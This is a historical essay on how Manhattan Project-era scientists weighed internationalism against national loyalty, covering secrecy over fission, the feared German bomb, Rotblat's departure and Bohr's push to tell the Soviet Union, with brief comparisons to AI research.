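# Nuclear-era scientists between internationalism and national loyalty, and what their record shows AI researchers

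## International science and the secret bomb projects

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs came out of a field that published openly and worked across borders. During the Second World War, many of them worked in secret for one state on the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme in which Britain and Canada were partners. Some felt no strain between their commitments to international science and to secret national work, but others did, at different moments and over different questions. Their responses have become a standard reference in arguments over what scientists owe their countries and everyone else.

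Scientific internationalism is the view that scientists form one community across borders and owe something to humanity as a whole. National loyalty is the duty, felt or legally enforced, to serve and protect one's own country, including by keeping its secrets. A cosmopolitan argument counts the interests of all people equally, whatever their country. Internationalists often use cosmopolitan arguments, but others can too. A general who argues that a weapon will save lives on both sides by shortening a war is making one.

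### Physics between the wars

According to the Nuclear Museum, an American history site, atomic research had three main centres at the end of the First World War: Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, Niels Bohr's group in Copenhagen, and Göttingen in Germany, where Max Born and James Franck led the physics. Bohr's institute, which opened in 1921, relied on visiting physicists. According to Aaserud's *Niels Bohr as fund raiser*, a Rockefeller-funded board paid for young physicists to spend a year or two there, among them Werner Heisenberg from Germany, Samuel Goudsmit from the Netherlands and George Gamow from the Soviet Union. They worked on whatever problem they thought most urgent and argued about it with Bohr.

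This arrangement was newer and more fragile than it looked. In 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including leading scientists, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct of the war, and afterwards the victors kept Germans out of the new international scientific unions until 1926. Physics Today's *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* (2023) reviews a book in which the historian Alexei Kojevnikov attributes Copenhagen's rise mainly to that quarrel. Physicists from both sides could meet in neutral Denmark, and its stable economy drew young Germans who would once have stayed at home. The internationalism of the 1920s was real, but it owed a good deal to Denmark and to American money.

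Then the Nazis broke up the German part of the community. Under a law of 7 April 1933, the government dismissed state employees, including professors, who had a Jewish grandparent or opposed the party. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) follows the physicists on a 1936 list of displaced scholars and finds that 36 went first to Britain and 30 to the United States. The dismissed physicists made up 15% of the physicists at German universities, but their work received 64% of the citations to German physics.

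Colleagues abroad organised the rescue. Rutherford became the first president of a British council that eventually helped more than 2,500 scholars reach Britain. Franck's front-line service in the First World War exempted him from the law, but he resigned his Göttingen chair in protest. Bohr found money for him and brought over a younger refugee, Otto Frisch, as Franck's assistant. Few episodes show scientific internationalism working so well. The rescue also moved many of Germany's best physicists to countries that would soon be fighting Germany, and it gave the refugees a second national loyalty, to the states that had taken them in.

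### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles of the atomic nucleus, and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split in two. The pieces together weighed slightly less than the original nucleus because the missing mass had become energy. Frisch called the process fission. News of it spread more freely than news of almost any later discovery that led to the bomb. Meitner and Frisch told Bohr, who reported it to a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010).

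When a uranium nucleus splits, it also releases neutrons, usually two. If on average *k* of them split another nucleus, one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation. The chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, runs steadily if *k* is exactly 1, as in a power reactor, and grows if *k* is above 1. With *k* = 2, about eighty generations would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. A small lump loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain the reaction, and the smallest amount that can sustain it is called the critical mass.

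Ordinary uranium will not explode because more than 99% of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only the 0.7% that is uranium-235 can. In a bomb, fast neutrons must carry the reaction, because a reaction carried by slow neutrons blows the metal apart before much of it has split. A uranium bomb therefore needs highly concentrated uranium-235. The two forms are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by their difference in weight, which is only three neutrons. With the equipment of 1940, a single laboratory instrument would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of separation at about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

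Whether such a bomb was practical depended on the critical mass, which early published estimates put in the tons. In February 1940 Frisch, by then in Britain, and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, calculated it for fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and got a pound or two. That was far too low (the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it made a bomb seem feasible with enough industrial effort. They sent the result to the British government in secret instead of publishing it.

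The other route begins with the common uranium-238. In a reactor, its nuclei absorb neutrons and turn, in two steps, into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium much more easily than they can separate two forms of uranium. But reactor plutonium contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction too early, so firing one piece of metal into another, as the uranium bomb did, is too slow. The designers instead had to crush a ball of plutonium inward with precisely shaped explosives. This technique, called implosion, was among the hardest problems of the project.

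### The Manhattan Project and its secrecy

Scientists began the secrecy themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent to the British Navy to keep it quiet. In 1939 he pressed Enrico Fermi, an Italian émigré at Columbia University in New York, to hold back results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to do the same and published in March and April. A week after the second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Ord suspects that physicists who wanted to publish their own hard-won findings were self-interested, but Bohr objected to secrecy on principle, believing that science had to stay open and stand above national disputes. Internationalism gave scientists reasons for both positions, because it included both the habit of sharing results with colleagues everywhere and a concern for humanity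 that, with Hitler in power, favoured silence.

It is hard to tell how much the silence achieved. Szilard got Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite works well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German physicists, who had measured graphite wrongly, never found their mistake. But Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it.

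Government control followed in June 1940, when Vannevar Bush, an engineer and Roosevelt's chief organiser of war research, stopped publication on uranium and barred foreign-born scientists from his committee, even though refugees had brought the matter to the president with Einstein's letter of 1939. In July 1941 a British committee codenamed MAUD judged a bomb feasible. The US Army took over construction in 1942, and that September General Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, took charge of the project.

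Groves spread the work over distant sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, and Hanford in Washington state made plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. At the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab), Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and had cost some $1.8 billion by the end of August 1945. Ord estimates that 500,000 people worked on it in total, while the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives well over 600,000.

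Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of the Manhattan Project's workers were scientists, and Los Alamos took only 4% of the money. First-rate physicists who had doubts had some leverage, because no country could have found many more like them in wartime. But their leverage was limited, because most of the project was construction and plant operation. The workforce largely did not know what it was making, and many learned from the radio after Hiroshima.

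The Nuclear Museum notes that nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission and that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Scientists resented this, and Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings within Los Alamos. More important for questions of loyalty, Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, adds that fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime policy on the bomb and that officials deliberately kept Congress out. Ord calls excluding the scientists a large mistake, since they did much of the best early thinking about what the weapon would mean. He has the benefit of hindsight, but the exclusion meant that for most of the war a scientist who questioned the purpose of the work had almost no authorised place to say so.

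The system did poorly as protection against spies. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) takes its figure from the number of leak investigations in the project's declassified history. Aftergood (2014) found in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that the compilers of that history still wrongly believed in 1944 that they had stopped any substantial espionage. Soviet officials had drawn a clue from the secrecy itself when the names of prominent American physicists vanished from the journals in 1940.

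The main events run from the discovery of fission to the first regular meetings of scientists across the Cold War divide.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission |
| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
| July 1941 | The MAUD committee reports that a bomb is feasible |
| September 1942 | Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
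| June 1945 | Met Lab scientists urge a demonstration of the bomb before any use in combat |
| July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders |
| June 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy; Soviet opposition defeats the plan by early 1947 |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly |
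| 1952–1953 | The United States and then the Soviet Union test hydrogen bombs, which add the fusion of light nuclei to fission |
| 1954 | A US government board holds hearings on Oppenheimer's security clearance |
| 1957 | Scientists from both blocs hold the first Pugwash conference, in Canada |

### Where the two loyalties part

For much of the war, national loyalty and internationalism did not conflict. A refugee physicist who joined the project in 1942, believing Germany was ahead, had a national reason to join because the country that had given refuge was at war. Any cosmopolitan argument also supported joining, since a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs threatened people everywhere, including Germans. Joining therefore reveals little about which loyalty moved a particular person.

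The agreement depended on the German threat. Wellerstein describes how a project that began as a deterrent to a German bomb became, without much debate, a project to produce a weapon for use, and how its target shifted to Japan, which had no bomb of its own. There was still a cosmopolitan case for continuing, because many estimates put the deaths from an invasion of Japan far above those from atomic bombing. But that case now had to be argued, and people who counted all lives equally could reject it. The two loyalties conflicted more sharply over sharing knowledge of the bomb. Citizens had a duty to keep the secret from the Soviet Union, even while it was an ally, but a physicist who feared an arms race might think, as Bohr did, that humanity would be safer if Moscow learned of the bomb early.

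The courses open to such a scientist were these:

- join the work, or stay with it;
- leave;
- persuade officials in private;
- protest, by a report or petition to the government;
- campaign in public for a law or a treaty;
- leak secrets to another country or to the public;
- talk to scientists on the other side in unofficial dialogue, meaning talks between experts from rival countries who do not formally represent their governments.

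These responses differ in how far they conflict with national loyalty. Scientists can petition officials or try to persuade them privately without revealing secrets, but this depends on someone in power being willing to listen. A public campaign is possible only once the public knows the subject exists, which in this case was not until August 1945. Leaking classified information breaks the law whatever the motive, while unofficial dialogue requires both governments to at least tolerate it. A scientist who leaves withdraws their own labour, but may change nothing else if they keep quiet about their reasons.

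People now put the same question to AI researchers. Their field also grew through open publication and draws its workforce from many countries, while governments increasingly treat its results as a source of national power. Ord offers the bomb as a reference case for technologies that could reshape human affairs, including AI. But he notes that in 2022 the world was not on the brink of total war, AI was not itself a weapon, and companies seemed more likely than national programmes to lead the work. The last difference complicates the comparison most, because a researcher at a company owes confidentiality to an employer, whose interests may differ from both the country's and humanity's.

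## Fear of a German bomb, 1939–1945

Refugees from fascist Europe, who owed more to international science than most people, did much of the early work of persuading Allied governments to build an atomic bomb. Szilard, one of these refugees, first asked his colleagues to stop publishing, and he turned to a government only after that had failed.

### The attempt to stop publication

When Szilard heard of fission in January 1939, he expected Fermi and Joliot-Curie to think of the chain reaction soon and meant to ask both to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. By Ord's account, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of the neutron chain reaction in the six years before. After the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard was therefore asking people to keep secret something that any good laboratory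 could find, and the plan would fail if even one of them refused.

In a cable explaining its refusal, Joliot-Curie's group in Paris said the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. Their April paper gave the number of neutrons that each fission releases, which was high enough for a chain reaction. They understood the military uses, and in May they applied for a French patent on a bomb, as *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) points out.

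Efforts to withhold research from publication worked better in 1940 than in 1939. In May 1940 the American physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper containing the idea behind the plutonium bomb. He asked whether he should keep it secret and agreed to delay publication. Gregory Breit, another physicist, persuaded American journals to show uranium papers to a committee before printing them. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley made plutonium that winter and sent its results to the *Physical Review*, but according to a book review in *Inference* (2021), the details were not published until after the war. Scientists could establish the date of a discovery without revealing it, which met one of the objections that physicists had raised in 1939.

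By then nearly everyone involved worked in the United States or for its future allies, so the agreement that held was in effect national, although Szilard had wanted an international one.

The policy of withholding results also had a gap, because in June 1940 a Berkeley team published the first step from uranium towards plutonium. Ord believes that rival programmes overlooked this paper, but Popp and colleagues report that German physicists read it and learned from it which new element might serve in a bomb. They also question the policy's best-known success, the withholding of Fermi's result on graphite. In their account, the German measurement was correct, because German graphite did contain too many impurities. Fermi's figure might still have shown the Germans that purer graphite would work, but they would have had to learn to make it.

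### Einstein's letter and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In the summer of 1939 Szilard turned to the American government, encouraged by two fellow Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller. On 2 August Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt saying that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. It cited two signs of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American uranium experiments. The requests were modest: a link between the government and the physicists, money for experiments and a secure supply of ore.

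Ord credits Szilard with the largest part in getting the American government involved. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt changed much. The committee Roosevelt set up in response had concluded by early 1941 that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to come soon, and by Ord's figures the country spent only $15 million on the subject in three years. The main push came from Britain. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over in 1941 to find out why nobody had answered the MAUD report and learned that the head of the American committee had filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Wellerstein is persuasive about the letter, but his argument only shifts responsibility to two other refugees, Frisch and Peierls, who had prompted the British to set up MAUD.

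Their memorandum of March 1940 is the clearest statement of the reasoning that led internationalists to arm one side. It ran roughly like this:

- A bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 was feasible, and no practical shelter could protect a population from it.
- Wind would spread the radioactive material, so Britain could hardly use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians. That might make it an unsuitable weapon for the country.
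- Frisch and Peierls had no evidence that anyone else had thought of it, but the theory was all in print, so Germany might well be developing it.
- The best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. Britain should start production quickly even if it never meant to attack with the result.

The memorandum's argument depends on the threat from Germany. It gives no reason to build the bomb if no enemy can have one, and no reason to drop it first. Its weak point is the inference that because two physicists in Birmingham had thought of the idea, others in Germany probably had too. Frisch defended this inference long afterwards, saying that the country was at war and the idea was, in words that Ord quotes, "reasonably obvious". It was less obvious than he supposed, since American scientists did not consider a bomb that used fast neutrons for about two years, and Popp and colleagues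 find that nobody in Germany ever wrote an equivalent of the memorandum.

### The German programme and the decision of 1942

Germany had a head start. Its uranium project began in September 1939 under the Army Ordnance Office, and for a time its reactor physics kept pace. In mid-1942, within a month or two of each other, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago each built an experimental pile that produced more neutrons than it absorbed. But the Leipzig pile held about 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons as graphite does, while Fermi's contained some 32,000 kilograms of graphite. The whole German project cost an estimated 10 million marks during the war, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

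Germany decided against a bomb in stages. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war, and the Army then handed the uranium project over to the Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Heisenberg and other physicists advised Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb had little chance of affecting the current war. Speer backed the V-2 instead, and the physicists continued with small reactor experiments.

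Historians still disagree about why Germany did not build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, holds that the scientists made as much progress as they could with the materials they had, and leaves readers to decide whether that counts as trying. Popp and colleagues sharply disagree, arguing that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function and nobody asked them to, so a German bomb programme "was never started". Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, thinks the Germans knew more than this. Army Ordnance estimated in 1942 that a bomb would take 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which was about right. He puts more weight on the Germans' judgement that the risk and expense were too great, and on their lack of fear of an Allied bomb.

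Few historians believe that the German physicists held back on moral grounds, a story some of the physicists encouraged after the war. A few did protect foreign laboratories. Heisenberg helped block a plan to move Copenhagen's cyclotron to Germany. The cyclotron, a particle accelerator, could have made samples of plutonium. Wolfgang Gentner kept members of the German project away from the cyclotron in Paris.

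Popp and colleagues compare German resources with what the Manhattan Project used and conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. It might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944, but only if it had begun a determined project by about the middle of 1940 and almost everything had gone well. The danger that Frisch and Peierls described was therefore small but real when they wrote, and it had almost certainly passed by the summer of 1942.

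### When the Allies found out

Allied officials saw little of this at the time. They knew that Germans had discovered fission, that Heisenberg had stayed, and that Germany held the Norwegian plant that made heavy water. According to HistoryNet, the Germans quickly rebuilt that plant after Allied raids. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Groves as saying that, until he had positive knowledge to the contrary, he assumed the best German scientists were at work with the full support of their government and industry.

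Some evidence against a German bomb had reached London. According to Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn’t Needed*, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist who spied for Britain in Berlin, reported in June 1942 that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb. Three German physicists visiting the Norwegian plant told the resistance the same thing. Also in 1942, Reginald Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, noticed that German journals were printing fission papers that their authors had evidently held back since 1940 or 1941, and concluded that the Germans no longer thought the subject worth hiding. Watson claims that the British kept all this from Washington until the end of 1943, partly because some officials feared that the news would weaken the Allied effort.

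This is a popular account, and "knew" is a strong word for what the British had. Watson allows that the reports could have been disinformation. Preston (2017) says the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered, while Houghton's dissertation on American nuclear intelligence dates the American finding to 1944. The best evidence came in November 1944, when the Alsos Mission, an American unit that followed the armies to look for nuclear research, entered Strasbourg and found German physicists' papers. Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head and an old Copenhagen colleague of Heisenberg's, concluded that Germany had had no meaningful weapons programme.

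Earlier reports that Germany was not building a bomb would probably not have stopped the Manhattan Project on their own. Wellerstein thinks that even if Heisenberg had told Bohr this outright in 1941, few people would have believed it without concrete proof. But the Allies did little to get proof. Ord finds it puzzling that they repeatedly sabotaged the heavy-water plant but hardly spied on the German programme it supplied.

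### Was there a race?

Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risk, argued in 2022 that the United States would not have made its enormous effort to build the bomb without the advocacy and labour of leading physicists, who contributed because they believed they were racing Hitler. No such race existed, since neither Germany nor Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious bomb programme during the war. The physicists' work therefore mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. Belfield suggests that the prospects for international control might have been much better if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. He offers the case as a warning to anyone who wants to hurry advanced AI because they believe a rival will build it anyway.

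The estimate of a decade is a guess. Fission was public knowledge, and several governments had people working on it before the Americans committed themselves. But it is hard to dispute that the American programme brought the bomb sooner. Wellerstein calls the programme the anomaly and notes that it still holds the record for the shortest time from a decision to a working weapon. Espionage against it also sped up the Soviet bomb.

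The usual reply is that the bomb was insurance. Let *p* be the chance of a German bomb in time to matter, *L* the harm if Hitler alone had one, *r* the share of that harm that an Allied bomb would prevent, and *C* the harm of bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Starting was worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The refugees had reason to think *L* was so large that even a *p* of a few per cent could justify the work. Ord calls it reasonable to worry most about Hitler having the only bomb, and Belfield himself grants that the scientists were arguably right on the evidence they had. Einstein also tied his decision to the German threat, telling *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

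Even so, signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, according to Ord, so the work raised the risk it was meant to insure against. The people who decided to pursue the bomb also did not bear all of the danger, because an arms race would threaten every country, including those with no part in the war.

In 1942 Arthur Compton, the director of the Met Lab, saw a limit to the risks that the German threat could justify. Teller had raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Further calculations persuaded the group that the danger was not real.

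The decision to start was defensible on the evidence of 1939 to 1941, and Belfield's claim that there was no race is too simple for those years. The claim is much stronger for the period after June 1942. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before, so it spent nearly all of the money after Germany had already decided not to race. Groves's rule made sense as a temporary assumption, but much less sense as a reason not to look harder at the German program.

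Lise Meitner's nephew Frisch went to Los Alamos, but she refused an invitation to work on the bomb even while the German threat seemed real, saying, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The mathematician Y Cooper quotes these words in Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* but gives no source. As quoted, her refusal did not depend on any estimate of what Germany was doing. Meitner also lived in neutral Sweden, where no country at war had a claim on her work.

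### Rotblat's departure and the decision to continue

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, accepted the threat of a German bomb as a reason to start work on one, and he acted on the same reasoning when the facts changed. In a passage that The Independent quotes, he wrote that his first reaction to the idea of a bomb in 1939 had been to put it out of his mind, but he feared that someone else would build one. He joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using such a weapon.

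The main source for what followed is Rotblat's essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), a long extract of which is on the Nuclear Museum's site as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944, Groves remarked over dinner at the house of James Chadwick, the leader of the British team, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat admitted that he could not vouch for the exact words. He had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day to hold down the German army, and he felt that the remark betrayed an ally. Conversations with Bohr about a coming arms race added to his unease.

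Even then, Rotblat stayed because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up on a bomb long before, and he asked to leave.

Security officers responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission, but he could easily disprove the file's account of his conversations. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. The worry was well founded, since she died in the Holocaust. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the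 train to New York and was never found. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He spent the rest of his academic career in medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash conferences.

Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. He asked colleagues, both before he left and long after, why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity: they wanted to see whether the calculations were right and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, in his judgement, had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide. That is one man's harsh impression of his colleagues, but it fits Richard Feynman's rueful admission that in the race against time he forgot to think about why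 he had joined (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*).

Secrecy also kept Rotblat's example from spreading. It is unclear how many people at Los Alamos had heard in December 1944 that the German project was over. But everyone knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and the work continued without a pause.

The officials in charge had never treated the bomb only as an answer to Germany. Byers quotes the minutes of a May 1943 policy committee meeting that favoured a concentration of Japanese ships as the target, partly because the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 an official asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the weapon. Groves answered that he had heard of no one doing so, and that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of all who had authorised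 the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead.

None of these reasons for continuing appears in the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The prospect of saving lives in Japan was a serious reason, but it was a new argument for a different use, and the scientists who had joined to deter Hitler had never had the chance to accept or reject it. They had also lost most of their power to affect the outcome. In 1940 and 1941, when hardly anyone knew what Germany was doing, a handful of physicists could persuade governments to act. By the time Rotblat had his answer, the first large plutonium reactor at Hanford had started up, and the project could easily spare him.

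By July 1945 the Met Lab in Chicago had solved its main technical problems and its work had slowed, so scientists there had time to ask what the bomb was now for. One of them, Leo Szilard, petitioned the president that month not to use it before giving Japan a chance to surrender.

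## Bohr's proposal to inform the Soviet Union, 1943–1950

More than a year before Szilard's petition, Niels Bohr was asking the American and British governments what they meant to do about the Soviet Union. In early 1943 he had turned down a secret invitation to Britain because he did not believe anyone could build a bomb during the war. That September he fled to Sweden to escape the German persecution of Danish Jews. The British flew him to London, where he learned how far the project had got. He joined the British team and spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) describes how Bohr then proposed to officials that the Allies tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the three powers could later negotiate international control, meaning an agreement or authority governing dangerous nuclear materials and activities.

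According to a 1964 lecture by Oppenheimer, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk to Stalin, or to someone with Stalin's authority, about the dangers ahead and a common responsibility for them. The public would hear of it only if the governments reached an understanding and the bomb worked. Bohr did not want to publish the secret or hand over designs.

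### The argument of the memoranda

Bohr gave his reasons in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944 and a supplement dated 24 March 1945. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes both at length. They are hard to read, and the published passages never name the Soviet Union, but the argument rests on four main claims.

Bohr began by claiming that the Allied lead would be temporary, and that the lasting danger to everyone might outweigh any advantage it gave. Physicists everywhere had known the principles before the war. The project was huge but had taken less effort than expected, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the materials and ways to make the explosions larger. In a letter of 7 September 1944, which a Soviet physics journal printed in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), Bohr added that all the victors would be able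 to draw on Germany's atomic experts. The Soviet test of 1949 and the hydrogen bombs that followed support his argument, but Oppenheimer, in an abridged lecture in The New York Review of Books, thought Bohr had expected bomb projects to become easier for other nations than they had by the 1960s.

Bohr next argued that control requires openness, meaning free access for every country to information about the others' science, industry and military preparations. If countries can prepare weapons in secret, a promise not to compete is worth little. In the 1945 memorandum he therefore asked for universal access to scientific discoveries and international supervision of every major technical enterprise. A standing committee of experts would advise on changes to the rules as the technology developed. Bohr thought supervision was feasible if inspectors had a right to see the work, because producing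 bomb materials took distinctive efforts.

Later history supports a weaker version of this. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, relying mainly on satellites to check compliance, even though the Soviet Union remained a closed country. But that agreement left both sides with thousands of weapons. Bohr wanted to prevent the competition altogether, which is much harder to verify, and he may well have been right about how much governments would have to reveal to achieve that.

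Bohr's most original claim, and his least secure, was that the need for control would itself help to create trust. He thought governments could judge one another's sincerity only by asking what each was prepared to concede. He also hoped that they would not yet have fixed positions on so new a problem, and that agreement on it would make older quarrels easier to settle. The United Nations negotiations after the war did not go this way. By 1950 Bohr had concluded that a constructive approach would need "an atmosphere of greater confidence", which negotiating was supposed to produce. He could fairly reply that the negotiations did not refute his claim, because nobody had tried his method early, among wartime allies, as he had recommended. But that also means the claim has no evidence to support it.

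Finally, Bohr warned in his 1945 memorandum that if the Allies waited until rival preparations were far advanced, their offer would look like coercion and no great nation would accept it. Later events fit this prediction. The United States did not present a plan for control until 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and Soviet opposition defeated the plan. But Stalin may have had other reasons for refusing, and might have turned down an early offer too.

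Bohr told Roosevelt and Churchill that, beyond the first few years, their countries' interests would coincide with humanity's, so he was not asking them to put humanity ahead of their own countries.

### Approaches to Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr's first important supporter was Sir John Anderson, Chancellor of the Exchequer and the minister in charge of the British bomb project. Aaserud writes that Anderson and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, sympathised with Bohr but thought it unwise to back him officially. They agreed that he could speak to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who was close to Roosevelt. Frankfurter, who had already heard something of the project, took Bohr's ideas to the president. He told Bohr that Roosevelt was impressed and wanted to discuss the matter with Churchill, and Bohr travelled to Britain with that message in April 1944.

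A letter from Peter Kapitza was waiting for Bohr in London. Kapitza, a Soviet physicist, had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years until the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning in 1934. He now invited Bohr to work in the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British secret service agreed that this might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and they wrote the reply together. In it, Bohr declined warmly and mentioned plans for scientific cooperation after the war. The letter later counted against Bohr even though he had taken it straight to the authorities, despite valuing personal ties of this kind more than almost anyone.

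Bohr met Churchill on 16 May. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression" and inarticulate whisper would keep him from persuading a prime minister who was preparing the Normandy landings. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had done nothing to prepare for the meeting. According to Oppenheimer, Churchill and Cherwell began bickering, and Bohr could hardly speak.

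Six days later Bohr wrote to Churchill to try to repair the damage from their meeting. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he passes on the president's message, admires the factories and praises the friendship between Britain and the United States. He refers to "an eventual competition" over the weapon and to the problem of control. But he doesn't mention the Soviet Union or the idea of telling anyone anything, so if Churchill had missed the proposal at the meeting, he could not have learned of it from the letter.

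Roosevelt was far more welcoming. He met Bohr on 26 August to discuss the July memorandum, expressed warm appreciation and promised to raise the subject with Churchill when they met in Quebec. Bohr came away greatly encouraged. In a letter of 7 September, he suggested that pre-war friendships between scientists might help to convey to other countries how much was at stake. He added that this should be done "with entire regard to security", but Oppenheimer suspected that the letter did harm. It reminded Roosevelt of Bohr's foreign colleagues less than two weeks before he and Churchill settled the matter.

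### The Hyde Park agreement

After Quebec the two leaders went to Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short note there on 19 September 1944. Churchill's copy, reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), has three clauses:

- The two leaders rejected a suggestion that the world should be informed about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. When a bomb was ready, they might, "after mature consideration", use it against the Japanese.
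- Full collaboration between the American and British governments would continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it.
- Officials were to enquire into Bohr's activities and make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Churchill also wrote to Cherwell that Bohr should be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Aaserud traces the suspicion mainly to Bohr's exchange with Kapitza, and less to his conversations with Frankfurter, who had no formal clearance.

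Oppenheimer called the agreement a near-total misunderstanding, since Bohr had never asked anyone to inform the world. The misunderstanding went beyond the two leaders. On 22 September Roosevelt questioned Vannevar Bush about how much Bohr knew and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush (1944) records in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he and Cherwell vouched for Bohr. But Bush summarised Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and the United States would keep by controlling the bomb. The last is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had argued.

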